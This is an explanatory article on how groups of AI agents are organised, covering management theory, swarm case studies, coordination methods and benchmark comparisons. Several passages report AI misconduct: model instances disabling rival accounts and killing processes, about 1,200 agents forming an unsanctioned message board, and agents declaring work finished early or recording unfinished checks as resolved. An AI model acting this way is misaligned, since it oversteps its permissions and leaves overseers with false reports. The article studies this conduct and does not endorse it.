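# Organisations of AI agents: hierarchy, shared norms, and coordination across model companies and cloud platforms

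## What an organisation of AI agents is and why agents would form one

An organisation of AI agents is a group of AI programs that divide up work, exchange messages and results, and pursue a shared goal, roughly as a firm's staff do. Companies use such groups to write software, analyse data, answer customers and do research. The people who build and study them borrow much of their vocabulary from the study of human organisations, with terms such as manager, worker, hierarchy and hand-off. Some of the theory behind these terms carries over well, but the parts that depend on facts about people, for instance that they tire, want promotion and exist in only one copy each, need rework.

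An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model reads its task, chooses an action, such as running code or opening a web page, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes or gives up. A swarm is many agents working at once and affecting one another's work, with or without a leader. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, reserve the narrower term "AI organisation" for systems whose agents have different roles, communicate and share a goal.

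Under those conditions, forty agents that each search a different file for bugs and never communicate are not an organisation. Neither are trading bots that bid against each other, since Shen and colleagues exclude competing agents. They define an agent as one language model that has received a role through a prompt, so the "research director" and the "web search intern" can be the same model with different instructions. They tested consultancies, in which managers, specialists and interns emailed the colleagues on their contact lists, and software teams, in which project managers divided the job into tickets for coders. Both kinds of group did better than a lone agent on business goals and worse on ethics. Agents can also organise without anyone planning the structure in advance. According to Redwood Research, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents came to share a message board that no one had sanctioned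 in July 2026.

### How large these groups have become

In September 2026 OpenAI used a system of coordinating agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The agents proved that a fluid starting from rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents running at once. They found it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

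On average, the agents used about 48,000 tokens, or some 36,000 words, for each message they sent. Unless the messages were very long, the agents used nearly all of those tokens for working and very few for talking to each other.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the 10,000 agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. When a side group of nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, staff moved agents off the other prize problems and showed them that solution. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts from them. In a firm, senior management would make these kinds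 of decisions about which projects to back, whom to reassign, and what one division should learn from another.

Anthropic's search of DNA databases left more to the agents. Its scientists wrote one brief, which asked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA) in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Each task had one agent to plan and carry it out and another to check the work, and the agents could add tasks of their own. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, according to Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. They scored 3,564 candidate partner families from about 200,000 enzyme clusters and filed 19 reports for people to read. One report described an unknown enzyme system beside a run of repeats resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind a well-known gene-editing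 tool. The finding came from a detour, when an agent reading raw DNA noticed the repeats "by eye" and counted them.

There is a dispute over how far the agents ran this search themselves. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its scientists with "only high-level direction". Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports two objections from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He suspects that people steered the search more than that, and he says the finding is essentially the same as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude.

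*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) gives a figure of around 950 agents, but this corresponds to 949 agent sessions over the whole run, whereas OpenAI's figure is 10,000 agents at one moment. By these counts, OpenAI's effort had about ten times as many agents as the DNA search, and it used some 600 times as much text as the DNA search's 215.6 million tokens. The DNA search meets the three conditions for an AI organisation because running a task and reviewing it are different roles. OpenAI's agents communicated and shared a goal, but the company's announcement describes no roles among them, so "swarm" is the safer word.

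### What theories of human organisation predict

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922). In his account, each office has a fixed area of competence and a place in a chain of command. Officials are appointed for their training, follow general rules, keep written files, and treat the post as separate from the person who holds it. He thought bureaucracy had spread because it was faster, more precise and more predictable than the alternatives.

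AI agents suit some parts of bureaucracy better than people do. An office that consists of a prompt is entirely separate from its holder, and any copy of the model can fill it at once. Keeping files takes agents almost no extra effort, since they write as they work, but they don't always use the files. In the AI Village, a long-running project, a few dozen agents from several developers share a group chat and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that these agents write onboarding guides but never point newcomers to them, and that they rediscover lessons they had already written down. Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall, whose agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. It grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents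 spent more time debating procedure than policy. Critics of human bureaucracy often blame this sort of growth on officials protecting their jobs, but Hall's agents had no jobs to protect.

In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, learn the price and strike a bargain for every job, and an employer who can direct an employee avoids much of this. Directing people also has costs, which rise as the firm grows, so a firm expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market.

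Agents lower both of those costs. An agent can brief a copy of itself without advertising a post, and it can query a hundred outside suppliers in the time a person takes to find one phone number. Whether firms grow therefore depends on which cost falls further.

Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's idea from the 1970s on, explained when trading through markets becomes expensive. No contract covers everything, and people exploit the gaps, which he called opportunism. The danger is worst for someone who has invested in an asset that only one customer can use, because that customer can demand a lower price. Putting both parties under one owner lets a boss settle whatever the contract left open.

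An agent that has spent six hours reading one company's code has an asset of this kind. Such knowledge gives a human employee bargaining power, but whoever controls an agent's software can fork the agent, which means duplicating it and everything in its working memory so that the two copies continue separately from the same point. The knowledge is then no longer scarce, which removes most of this problem.

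Opportunism is harder to get rid of. Copies of one model have no careers, but their prompts give them goals, and these can conflict even though the copies share the same training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same model each had to port the same program to a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. Instances of every model tested soon took the others for saboteurs and retaliated by disabling accounts and killing rival processes. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

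The contract one level up, between the developer and the model, also has a gap. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the reward that a developer trains a model on to an incomplete contract. The reward cannot cover every case, so even a tireless agent may work on something nobody asked for.

Herbert Simon studied administration before helping to found AI research. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he treated organisations as a way for people with limited attention and partial knowledge to make tolerable decisions. An organisation breaks a large aim into smaller ones and gives each member the facts and goals relevant to their part. Of all these ideas, Simon's needs the least change to apply to AI agents.

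A language model can work directly only with the text in its context window, its working memory, and a long job fills it. In the AI Village, an agent must stop after 40 actions and decide what to add to its memory file. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. The notes keep the agent's conclusions but tend to leave out its doubts. According to Kozobarich, an agent can then repeat work because the notes left something out or, worse, read that an issue "has been resolved" and build on a check that nobody finished.

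Hand-offs between agents have the same problem. The sender has to write down what matters, and the receiver has to read it and then rediscover or do without whatever was left out. When a job consists mostly of understanding a situation, as with a one-line fix in a large program, passing on the context can take as much effort as doing the work. Forking an agent avoids the briefing because the copy inherits everything, but the copy's memory is then as full as the original's. A summary leaves room to think but loses detail. Merging two forks that have worked separately is harder still, because each has information the other lacks and someone has to write up both. OpenAI did this kind of merge by summary when it used Codex to pool its groups' insights.

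Span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise, turns the limit on attention into arithmetic. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas pointed out that a manager has to keep track of relations among subordinates as well as of each subordinate. Counting every combination, he arrived at

n(2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

relations for n subordinates. Five subordinates give 100 and six give 222. The formula exaggerates, since most combinations never matter, but it shows why the load grows much faster than the headcount. The usual remedy is layers. At eight subordinates to a manager, 10,000 workers need 1,431 managers in five layers. At 100 to a manager they need 101 managers in two.

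The number of workers an agent can manage depends on how many of their reports it can take in and still reason well. Suppose an agent has room for a million tokens and reads reports from 10,000 workers at once, far more than any human manager oversees directly. Each worker then gets only 100 tokens, or about 75 words.

None of these theories had to account for workers with identical training. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". This similarity can help, because the agents have less to explain to each other, but it also makes a second opinion less useful. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% do. Agents on a single model, Claude Mythos 5, both ran and reviewed the DNA search, so it falls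 somewhere between these two cases.

### Whether automated firms would outgrow human ones

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI agents would form organisations. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel, 2025), an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines firms staffed entirely by AI that can do almost anything a person can. Patel is only "25% sure" that this picture is roughly right. He mainly argues that people focus too much on how clever one AI will be and overlook what a firm gains when its staff are digital.

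Patel's argument starts with copying. A firm that has trained one superb AI engineer can run a million copies, paying only for the computing power, and it can also copy a whole team that works well together. Managers can be copied too. Google's 30,000 middle managers could all be copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reviewing every code change according to "a single coherent vision". A central copy would then absorb what all the others had learned, so the head of the firm would know what was happening throughout it. Patel thinks it could make sense to spend $100 billion a year running that central copy, since computing power would be the only scarce input.

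Patel's last step is an argument about evolution from the writer Gwern Branwen. Human companies compete, but a brilliant one cannot reproduce because its people and culture can't be copied. An AI firm could copy itself whole, so selection would act on entire firms and improve them quickly. Citing Coase, Patel concludes that firms will probably become much larger than they are now. He does not predict a single firm that owns everything, because internal plans need the outside test of profit and loss, and a firm that grows too large risks drifting away from market demand.

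Hadfield and Koh, writing for a handbook on the economics of AI, also ask why one big firm does not produce everything, and review the answers economists have given since the 1930s: coordination, monitoring, the difficulty of transferring knowledge, and bureaucracy. They observe that these obstacles "seem *intrinsic* to humans but not to AI". People talk slowly and mostly dislike work, whereas agents exchange information almost instantly and designers can try to train them not to shirk. Firms might then grow in scale, as agents generate data that improves every other copy. They might also spread across industries, as skills transfer and coordination gets easier. In one model that Koh built with Chen and Elliott, falling organisational costs and overlapping skills suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few that operate everywhere. Hadfield and Koh do not say whether this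 would be bad, since a large firm need not have market power and market power need not hurt consumers.

They state all this conditionally, and the tipping result depends on a fall in the cost of organising inside the firm. But elsewhere in the same chapter they expect agents that shop and compare prices to cut the cost of using markets, which by Coase's reasoning would favour smaller firms. Patel's essay counts only the saving inside the firm. Until somebody compares the two savings, the prediction of giant firms is a guess that the saving inside the firm will be larger.

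Patel's other large assumption is that a firm of copies has no principal–agent problem, meaning that every employee shares the firm's goals. The fight over programming languages is evidence against this assumption for present models, though the truces among Mythos 5 agents suggest that the problem may be fixable. Patel concedes in a footnote that the AI managers would know everything about the firm while the human shareholders would know "roughly nothing", a version of the problem that copying would make worse.

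A million copies of one engineer also share that engineer's blind spots. Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms run copies of the same agent, mistakes no longer cancel out across the economy. They cite as a precedent the Flash Crash of 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

They also ask who in a mixed organisation should decide last, and for this they turn to a model by Zhong (2025). Take a decision with a right and a wrong answer that passes through several hands. Each agent fixes an existing error with probability c and introduces a new one with probability e. If the decision is right with probability p when it reaches an agent, it leaves that agent right with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c. Working this through for two agents, A and B, the chance of ending up right is higher with B last exactly when

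c_B / e_B > c_A / e_A.

So the agent with the best ratio of errors fixed to errors introduced should go last, even if another fixes more errors outright. Suppose agent A fixes 60% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers, while agent B fixes 30% and spoils 2%. If the initial answer has an even chance of being right, the final answer is right 81% of the time when A goes first and 79.2% when B does. Hadfield and Koh think that people belong at the end of the chain for now, and that further progress could reverse the order or remove people from the chain. The model doesn't specify who defines an error, which matters a great deal when the firm and the public disagree about what counts as one.

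### The argument over middle management

Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and the investor Roelof Botha argue that AI has made middle management redundant. They start from span of control, the number of people one leader can manage, which they put at three to eight. Every layer above that, they say, exists to route information that the next layer cannot hold, and AI can now do the routing. Their argument appears in *From artificial general intelligence to artificial collective intelligence*, a blog essay by a writer with management training who runs a team of agents and does not code.

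The blogger agrees that managers may disappear but argues that the layers will remain. A model's output gets worse when its context is long, and worse still when that context mixes several subjects. An agent that sorts support tickets should not also have the company's strategy in its context, because that would make it slower, more expensive and less reliable. Something therefore has to decide which agent sees what, and who checks the result. The essay's main outside evidence is OrgAgent, a framework with separate layers for governance, execution and compliance, which beat flat arrangements on reasoning benchmarks while using 46–79% fewer tokens. Reasoning benchmarks are quite different from running a company, and the rest of the case rests on one person's experience.

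The reply is stronger than that evidence suggests, because the firm Patel imagines has layers too. Its central mind, which sends out specialised copies and reabsorbs what they learn, is a head office with branches. The copies have to compress their reports, and if there are enough of them, some will have to combine the reports of others. Patel avoids this by supposing that future models will exchange their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication". Even then, a footnote in the essay suggests that firms may prefer to keep communication in discrete tokens, such as words, because the narrow channel forces a sender to work out what matters.

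Anthropic tested how well groups of four agents pool what they know when choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four held pointed to the wrong choice, and each of the deciding facts was held by only one agent. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, because the agents relied on the facts they all shared. Groups of Mythos 5 agents managed about 85%. The loss from spreading knowledge across agents is therefore large, but it shrinks with better models, so a layer that only carries messages will be harder to justify as models improve. The blogger also gives a separate reason for structure, which is to control access. A customer-service agent should see the customer's record but not the personnel files, however much it could remember.

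## How work is divided, assigned and merged

In a group of agents, one agent, the orchestrator, is usually in charge. It splits the task, gives the parts to workers and combines their results. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that surveys of the field treat this arrangement as the default.

### One task from start to finish

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes one such task in unusual detail. In July 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, gave a swarm the 835-page manual for SQLite, a widely used database engine, and told it to reimplement the engine in Rust. The agents had no access to the internet, the original code or its tests. Lin tried several combinations of models on both an old and a new version of Cursor's software, and the old version's failures show what the new one had to fix.

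A planner, Cursor's name for an orchestrator, first divides the goal into parts and passes any part that is still too big to a subplanner, which divides it again. Each open question must go to exactly one agent. In the old version, two planners could design the same component without knowing about each other. One of its runs spread the engine over 54 packages of code, including three for SQL, the database query language. The new version settled on nine packages early and never added another. Lin achieved this mainly by changing the prompts to require that planners make design decisions themselves and not leave the same decision to two branches.

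Some jobs are hard to divide. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and only the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the problem was in the files the agents' compiler had handled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

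Agents also misjudge how many parts to split work into. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports that planners in an earlier swarm, which built a web browser, produced only a few tasks when told to generate "many tasks", but were far more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. An early Anthropic research system had the opposite problem and started 50 subagents for simple queries, according to the company write-up that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*.

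A worker usually starts without the orchestrator's conversation, so its assignment has to make sense on its own. The same write-up recommends giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits. Vague wording does more damage than it would with a single agent, because every worker acts on it. When the browser swarm's instructions referred to implementing specifications, agents worked in detail on features that hardly anyone uses.

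Each of Cursor's workers has its own copy of the code and only its own part of the job in its context window. Lin suspects this separation helps more than working in parallel does, because a planner that never writes code keeps its context free for the plan. This fits Simon's account of limited attention, but Lin did not test the two effects separately.

Separation also leaves workers unaware of each other, and they avoid touching core code even when it needs to change. In the new version, an agent may break core code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. Everything that relied on the old code then fails to compile, and each agent that hits the error finds the comment and adapts its own part, so the agents don't have to message each other.

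When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that set the task one hand-off containing the result, the worker's concerns, its departures from the plan and anything it found on the way. These reports pile up. If Claude directs subagents turn by turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "every result goes into a context window", according to the tool's documentation. Claude can instead write a script that starts the workers and collects their results. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts that run tens to hundreds of subagents, and Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* gives the limits as 16 at once and 1,000 per run. The plan can't be lost because it is written into the script, but the script can respond to surprises only in ways that Claude thought of when writing it.

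Developers disagree about how strictly to check results. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system in which a supervisor must accept completed work before any task that depends on it can start. Cursor tried something similar with the browser, requiring every commit (a saved change to the shared code) to be free of errors. A single typo could then stop the whole swarm while many agents tried to fix it. Lin decided to let small errors through and recommends a clean-up before release. Carlini instead made checking stricter, adding automatic tests late in the project because new features kept breaking old ones. The number of agents probably explains some of the difference, since a blocked change holds up 16 agents in Carlini's project and several hundred in Cursor's.

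Parts that have each been accepted may still fail together. In OneManCompany, a parent task counts as finished once all its subtasks are. Carlini had to search for pairs of files that compiled correctly on their own but failed in combination. Under OneManCompany's rule, such a fault would go undetected unless someone had made testing the combination a subtask. Cursor's new version relies on several kinds of reviewer. Some see the worker's whole transcript, while others see only its output or only the code. Lin also tried reviewers built on different models. None caught everything, but their mistakes differed enough that they caught more together than any one did alone.

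The old version broke down at merging. With Grok 4.5 in every role, it made 68,000 commits in about two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents had made clashing changes to the same file. One file alone had 7,771 conflicts, and 1,173 agents had worked on it. Lin paused the run. The new version, with the same model, had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. It committed changes at about a 70th of the pace, or fewer than a thousand commits in the first two hours. Most of the old swarm's activity, then, was agents interfering with one another's work. In January, Lin had told Willison that most of the browser swarm's commits had no conflicts because the system divided the work well, so a design that copes with one task and model may fail on another.

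Lin also changed position on who should settle conflicts. Cursor at first had an "integrator" agent that inspected and merged everything, and hundreds of workers had to wait for it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin explains that the company removed it because workers could already handle conflicts themselves. By July, Lin had found that workers handled conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. Cursor now uses a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

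Code is comparatively easy to merge because programmers write it in lines and most edits are local, but agents that keep a shared knowledge base reorganise and rewrite whole passages. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, the database company Chroma reports that merging such text with Git, the standard tool for code, discarded more finished work than any other method it tested.

The last step is stopping, and agents can stop too early or fail to stop. The single agent that first attempted Cursor's browser repeatedly announced success long before the browser was finished. Carlini's agents ran in a loop that restarted each one whenever it finished, although one accidentally ended its own loop by killing the program that ran it. OneManCompany sets three limits: a task goes to a higher supervisor after three rounds of review, it counts as failed after an hour, and the project pauses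 when the budget runs out. Yu and colleagues prove that these limits ensure every project ends, as long as the underlying tools obey the time limit. The proof does not guarantee quality, because a failed project also counts as ended.

### What the extra agents cost

If every agent has the same hourly price, splitting a job among several agents multiplies its cost by the number of agents divided by the speed-up. Four agents that finish in half the time therefore cost twice as much as one. Anthropic's research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research*, although a chat also does much less work.

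Cheaper workers can reverse this. In the SQLite runs, workers used at least 69% of the tokens, so their price mattered most. A run with GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. With Opus 4.8 planning and the cheaper Composer 2.5 doing the work, the run cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. The databases from both runs eventually passed every test. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Opus 4.8 working alone cost $5,153, but Lin graded the solo runs only informally.

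A short plan can be expensive to carry out. Fable 5 used far fewer tokens than Opus 4.8 to plan, and its planning cost slightly less, but the Composer workers under it used several times as many tokens as those under Opus. Judging by the published totals, Fable's workers must have cost over $1,300, more than three times as much as Opus's. Lin reports only one run of each combination, so chance could explain a good part of that gap.

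### Layered hierarchies

An orchestrator with too many workers to direct needs other orchestrators below it. OneManCompany is modelled closely on a firm. Its only human is the chief executive, and the founding staff are agents with titles such as chief operating officer and human resources manager. The human resources agent recruits specialists from a marketplace of ready-made agents, reviews them every three projects and eventually removes those that keep failing.

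In one project the human asked for a street-fighting game. The operating officer had an art agent draw the characters and a developer agent build the game from the drawings. A human tester then found that the animation frames had not been cut apart properly. The executive assistant passed the complaint to the operating officer, and the two agents decided to give the art agent a new tool for cutting up images. The art agent then redid the work. The hierarchy let an agent with a view of the whole project choose the remedy, whereas the developer agent might have just patched the game.

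The main argument for a tree, in which each agent except the top one has a single manager, is that it needs fewer links. A tree of 100 agents has 99 links, while 100 agents that all talk to each other have 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. But a tree has only one route between any two agents, so a manager that fails cuts off every agent below it.

Every extra level also adds a hand-off. With a span of ten, 10,000 workers need 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 managers in four levels, so an instruction goes through five hand-offs on its way from the user to a worker. If each hand-off keeps the meaning 98% of the time, the meaning survives all five with probability

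0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

If each hand-off has a 98% chance of passing a message on accurately, an instruction that goes through five hand-offs would reach nearly 1,000 of the 10,000 workers garbled, on average. A worker's question to the user and the reply go through ten hand-offs in total, which leaves an 82% chance that neither is garbled. The 98% is only an illustration, and the number of workers affected could be far from the average, because a mistake at the top reaches everyone while a mistake at the bottom reaches one worker.

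Cursor's planners record design decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision includes a reference to its document, and the compiler checks that reference. Lin introduced this to stop planners from undoing each other's changes, but it also helps workers, who can read the original decision instead of relying on an account relayed through several agents.

### Pipelines with a judge

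Cursor tried a pipeline before adopting its tree. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to workers, and a separate judge decided at the end whether to run another round. Each round started fresh, which kept agents from drifting. Making one agent responsible for the whole job also solved many of the coordination problems in Cursor's first, leaderless attempt.

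The pipeline's weakness is that everyone waits for the slowest worker. If 99 workers need ten minutes and one needs an hour, the round lasts an hour and the workers are busy, on average, for less than a fifth of it. Planning everything in advance also meant agents heading in a bad direction carried on until the next round.

Lin next merged the planner into the executor and dropped the judge, since agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to completion. The executor then began to stop at random, do the work itself and declare the job finished too early. Lin attributes this to the executor having too many duties, including judging whether it was done. That seems right, and it suggests the judge had been more useful than it seemed. The final design split planning among many agents, and its root planner has no information about whether a worker has taken a task, or which one.

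### Shared boards without a leader

Agents can coordinate through a shared board instead of a manager. Each agent reads what has accumulated on the board and adds its own contribution. Researchers have long called this a blackboard. A board can also be used alongside a manager. According to Anthropic, agent teams in Claude Code, an experimental feature, have a lead as well as a shared task list and messages between agents.

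In Cursor's first swarm, all agents had equal rank. They used one shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and update their status. Each agent had to lock the file before writing to it, so that two could not write at once. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got only as much done as two or three would have. A version without locks ran more smoothly, but agents chose small, safe changes and none took on the hard parts.

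Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator either, and they produced a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small file named after it. If two tried to claim the same task, Git made the second choose another. Agents got in each other's way only in that case, whereas Cursor's agents had to queue for one file whatever they were trying to do. The compiler came with a long list of failing tests, so agents could see what needed doing without being assigned tasks. The arrangement broke down when they reached the kernel, which had no such list. Coordinating through a shared task list without a leader seems to depend heavily on the work already being divided into tasks.

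A system for assigning work also has to handle agents that claim a task and then crash. *The Agent Org Chart Was Wrong, But So Was I*, by Models Do Things, describes how Gas Town, an orchestration system by the programmer Steve Yegge, does this. An agent must run any work it finds waiting for it, on the assumption that the previous worker crashed partway through, and it can query its predecessors' sessions.

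### Markets in which agents bid for work

Bidding among programs goes back to the Contract Net Protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. A manager announces a task and a deadline. Suitable programs that are free reply with bids describing what they can offer. The manager awards the contract to the best bidder, which does the work and reports back, or announces parts of it for others to bid on. Agachan and colleagues describe this as allocating tasks by negotiation rather than command. The manager doesn't need to know in advance who can do what, which is useful when programs come and go. But each task requires a round of messages, and a bid may overstate what the program can do. The second problem is worse with language models, because a prompt can describe a model as an expert without giving it any expertise.

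Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, make agents pay for overrating themselves. Each agent in their system has a prompt that decides when it should step in, a prompt that decides what it does, a fixed bid and some virtual money. At each step of a problem, the agents whose conditions hold enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid b to whichever agent acted before it and collects any reward r that the task pays out:

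winner's wealth ← winner's wealth − b + r

previous winner's wealth ← previous winner's wealth + b

The first winner pays its bid to the house, and each later winner pays the one before it. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 3 and a verifier 4, and a correct answer earns the verifier 10. The planner and the executor then gain 1 each, and the verifier gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the planner and the executor still gain 1 each, but the verifier loses 4. Wrong answers therefore affect the earlier agents slowly, because the executor keeps being paid until the verifier has lost money over several problems and gone bankrupt.

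Every agent pays rent between problems. The system deletes agents with negative wealth and replaces them with either variations on rich agents or corrected versions of failed ones. It sets a new agent's bid just above its competitors' in the first auction the agent can enter, which guarantees it one trial.

In the project's paper, an agent's bid never changes after its first auction. The agent judges only whether to enter, which is much less than a Contract Net bidder puts into a bid. No money moves during testing, so the market becomes a ranking in which the highest-placed agent that considers itself relevant acts. Harvard's own account of the project, *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), describes the bidding differently, with agents that estimate their suitability and bid accordingly.

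In the best-known result, groups built on the small model Llama 3.1 rose from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of maths problems, but that was their best run. They averaged 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single agent free to tackle the whole problem, though each group member could write only about 128 tokens at a time. On financial research the groups averaged 52.5%, against 45.0% for the single agent. Removing the auction cut the groups' score to 48.0%, and no longer replacing failed agents cut it to 26.0%, so replacing agents mattered much more than bidding. The groups had 10 to 17 members, and people wrote the rules of the market.

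### A formal definition

All these arrangements combine a choice of team with a procedure for turning its contributions into one result. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separate the two. They define an organisation as

O = (R, μ, κ, ρ).

R is a set of roles drawn from the nine that the management researcher Meredith Belbin identified in human teams. The function μ assigns a model to each role. κ is one of the theorist Henry Mintzberg's five ways of coordinating: mutual adjustment, direct supervision, or standardising processes, outputs or skills. ρ marks each role as Responsible (does the work), Accountable (answers for it), Consulted or Informed. At most one role may be Accountable.

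A four-agent software team might look like this:

| Job | Belbin role (R) | Model (μ) | Responsibility (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Coordinator | Opus 4.8 | Accountable |
| Coder | Implementer | Composer 2.5 | Responsible |
| Tester | Completer Finisher | Composer 2.5 | Responsible |
| Reviewer | Monitor Evaluator | GPT-5.5 | Consulted |

Here κ is direct supervision. Changing it to mutual adjustment would make the team more like Carlini's. The procedure, such as voting, debate, or planning and then executing, is not part of O, so a developer can change the procedure and keep the same team.

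Chen and colleagues used this separation to test whether it matters which agent is accountable, by moving the Accountable tag between agents in an otherwise identical team. Under voting and debate, which never use the tag, average scores stayed within 0.04 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. When the accountable agent wrote the final answer, moving the tag from an agent running GLM-5.2 to one running DeepSeek raised the score on a set of multi-step factual questions in all three repeats. Each test had only ten questions, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The better choice of accountable agent also changed with the dataset and the models.

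The tag made a difference only by changing which model wrote the answer. An accountable employee has something to lose if the work is bad, but ρ includes nothing equivalent for an agent. In the software team above, making the lead accountable would have an effect only if the coder's changes had to pass through the lead before entering the shared code.

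## Whether hierarchy and more agents help

Researchers usually test how to organise agents by giving the same tasks to groups arranged in different ways, often with a lone agent for comparison. In one experiment, agents arranged like a company beat a flat team, but in two others, teams with a manager did worse than teams without one. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the experiments defined hierarchy differently and used different kinds of flat team.

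### Tests of managers against flat teams

The company-like arrangement is *OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the layered framework that came up in the argument over middle management. Three executive agents plan the work and decide how many others it needs. A drafter then writes an answer, which a reviewer and sometimes a specialist help to improve. Two more agents put the answer into the required format and check the formatting. In the flat version, seven of these agents discuss the question as equals for up to three rounds, and all of them read the whole discussion.

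Wang and colleagues tested both versions and a single agent on three sets of questions. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs. MuSR questions need inferences from long stories, such as murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage, some of which can't be answered from the passage. The scores below are out of 100, in the order single agent / flat team / hierarchy.

| Questions | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
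|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 51 / 50 / 69 | 38 / 48 / 58 | 12 / 15 / 33 |
| MuSR | 29 / 62 / 65 | 51 / 69 / 60 | 10 / 37 / 34 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 31 / 29 / 63 | 27 / 31 / 63 | 25 / 28 / 45 |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and always used fewer tokens, but it still used many more than a single agent. On SQuAD 2.0 with GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy used 3,245 tokens per question, the flat team 15,683 and the single agent 458.

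Part of the hierarchy's large gain on SQuAD 2.0 came from declining to answer unanswerable questions. With GPT-5 mini, the hierarchy declined 23% of these and the flat team 3%. About a third of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, and at that share declining explains only six or seven points of a 35-point gain. The form of the answers may explain much of the rest. The score depends on how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, so a correct two-word answer inside a ten-word sentence scores only 33. In the hierarchy, one agent has the final job of fitting the answer to the test, whereas in the flat team that agent is only one of seven contributing to the answer. A lone GPT-5 mini scored just 31 on a reading test where most of the answers are phrases in the passage, which suggests that it lost many marks because of how it worded its answers.

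Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, came to the opposite conclusion from more than 20,000 runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents. The main comparison was between four ways of coordinating:

- A coordinator assigns every role, and the other agents then work in parallel.
- Agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
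- Agents announce the roles they intend to take, then make a final choice.
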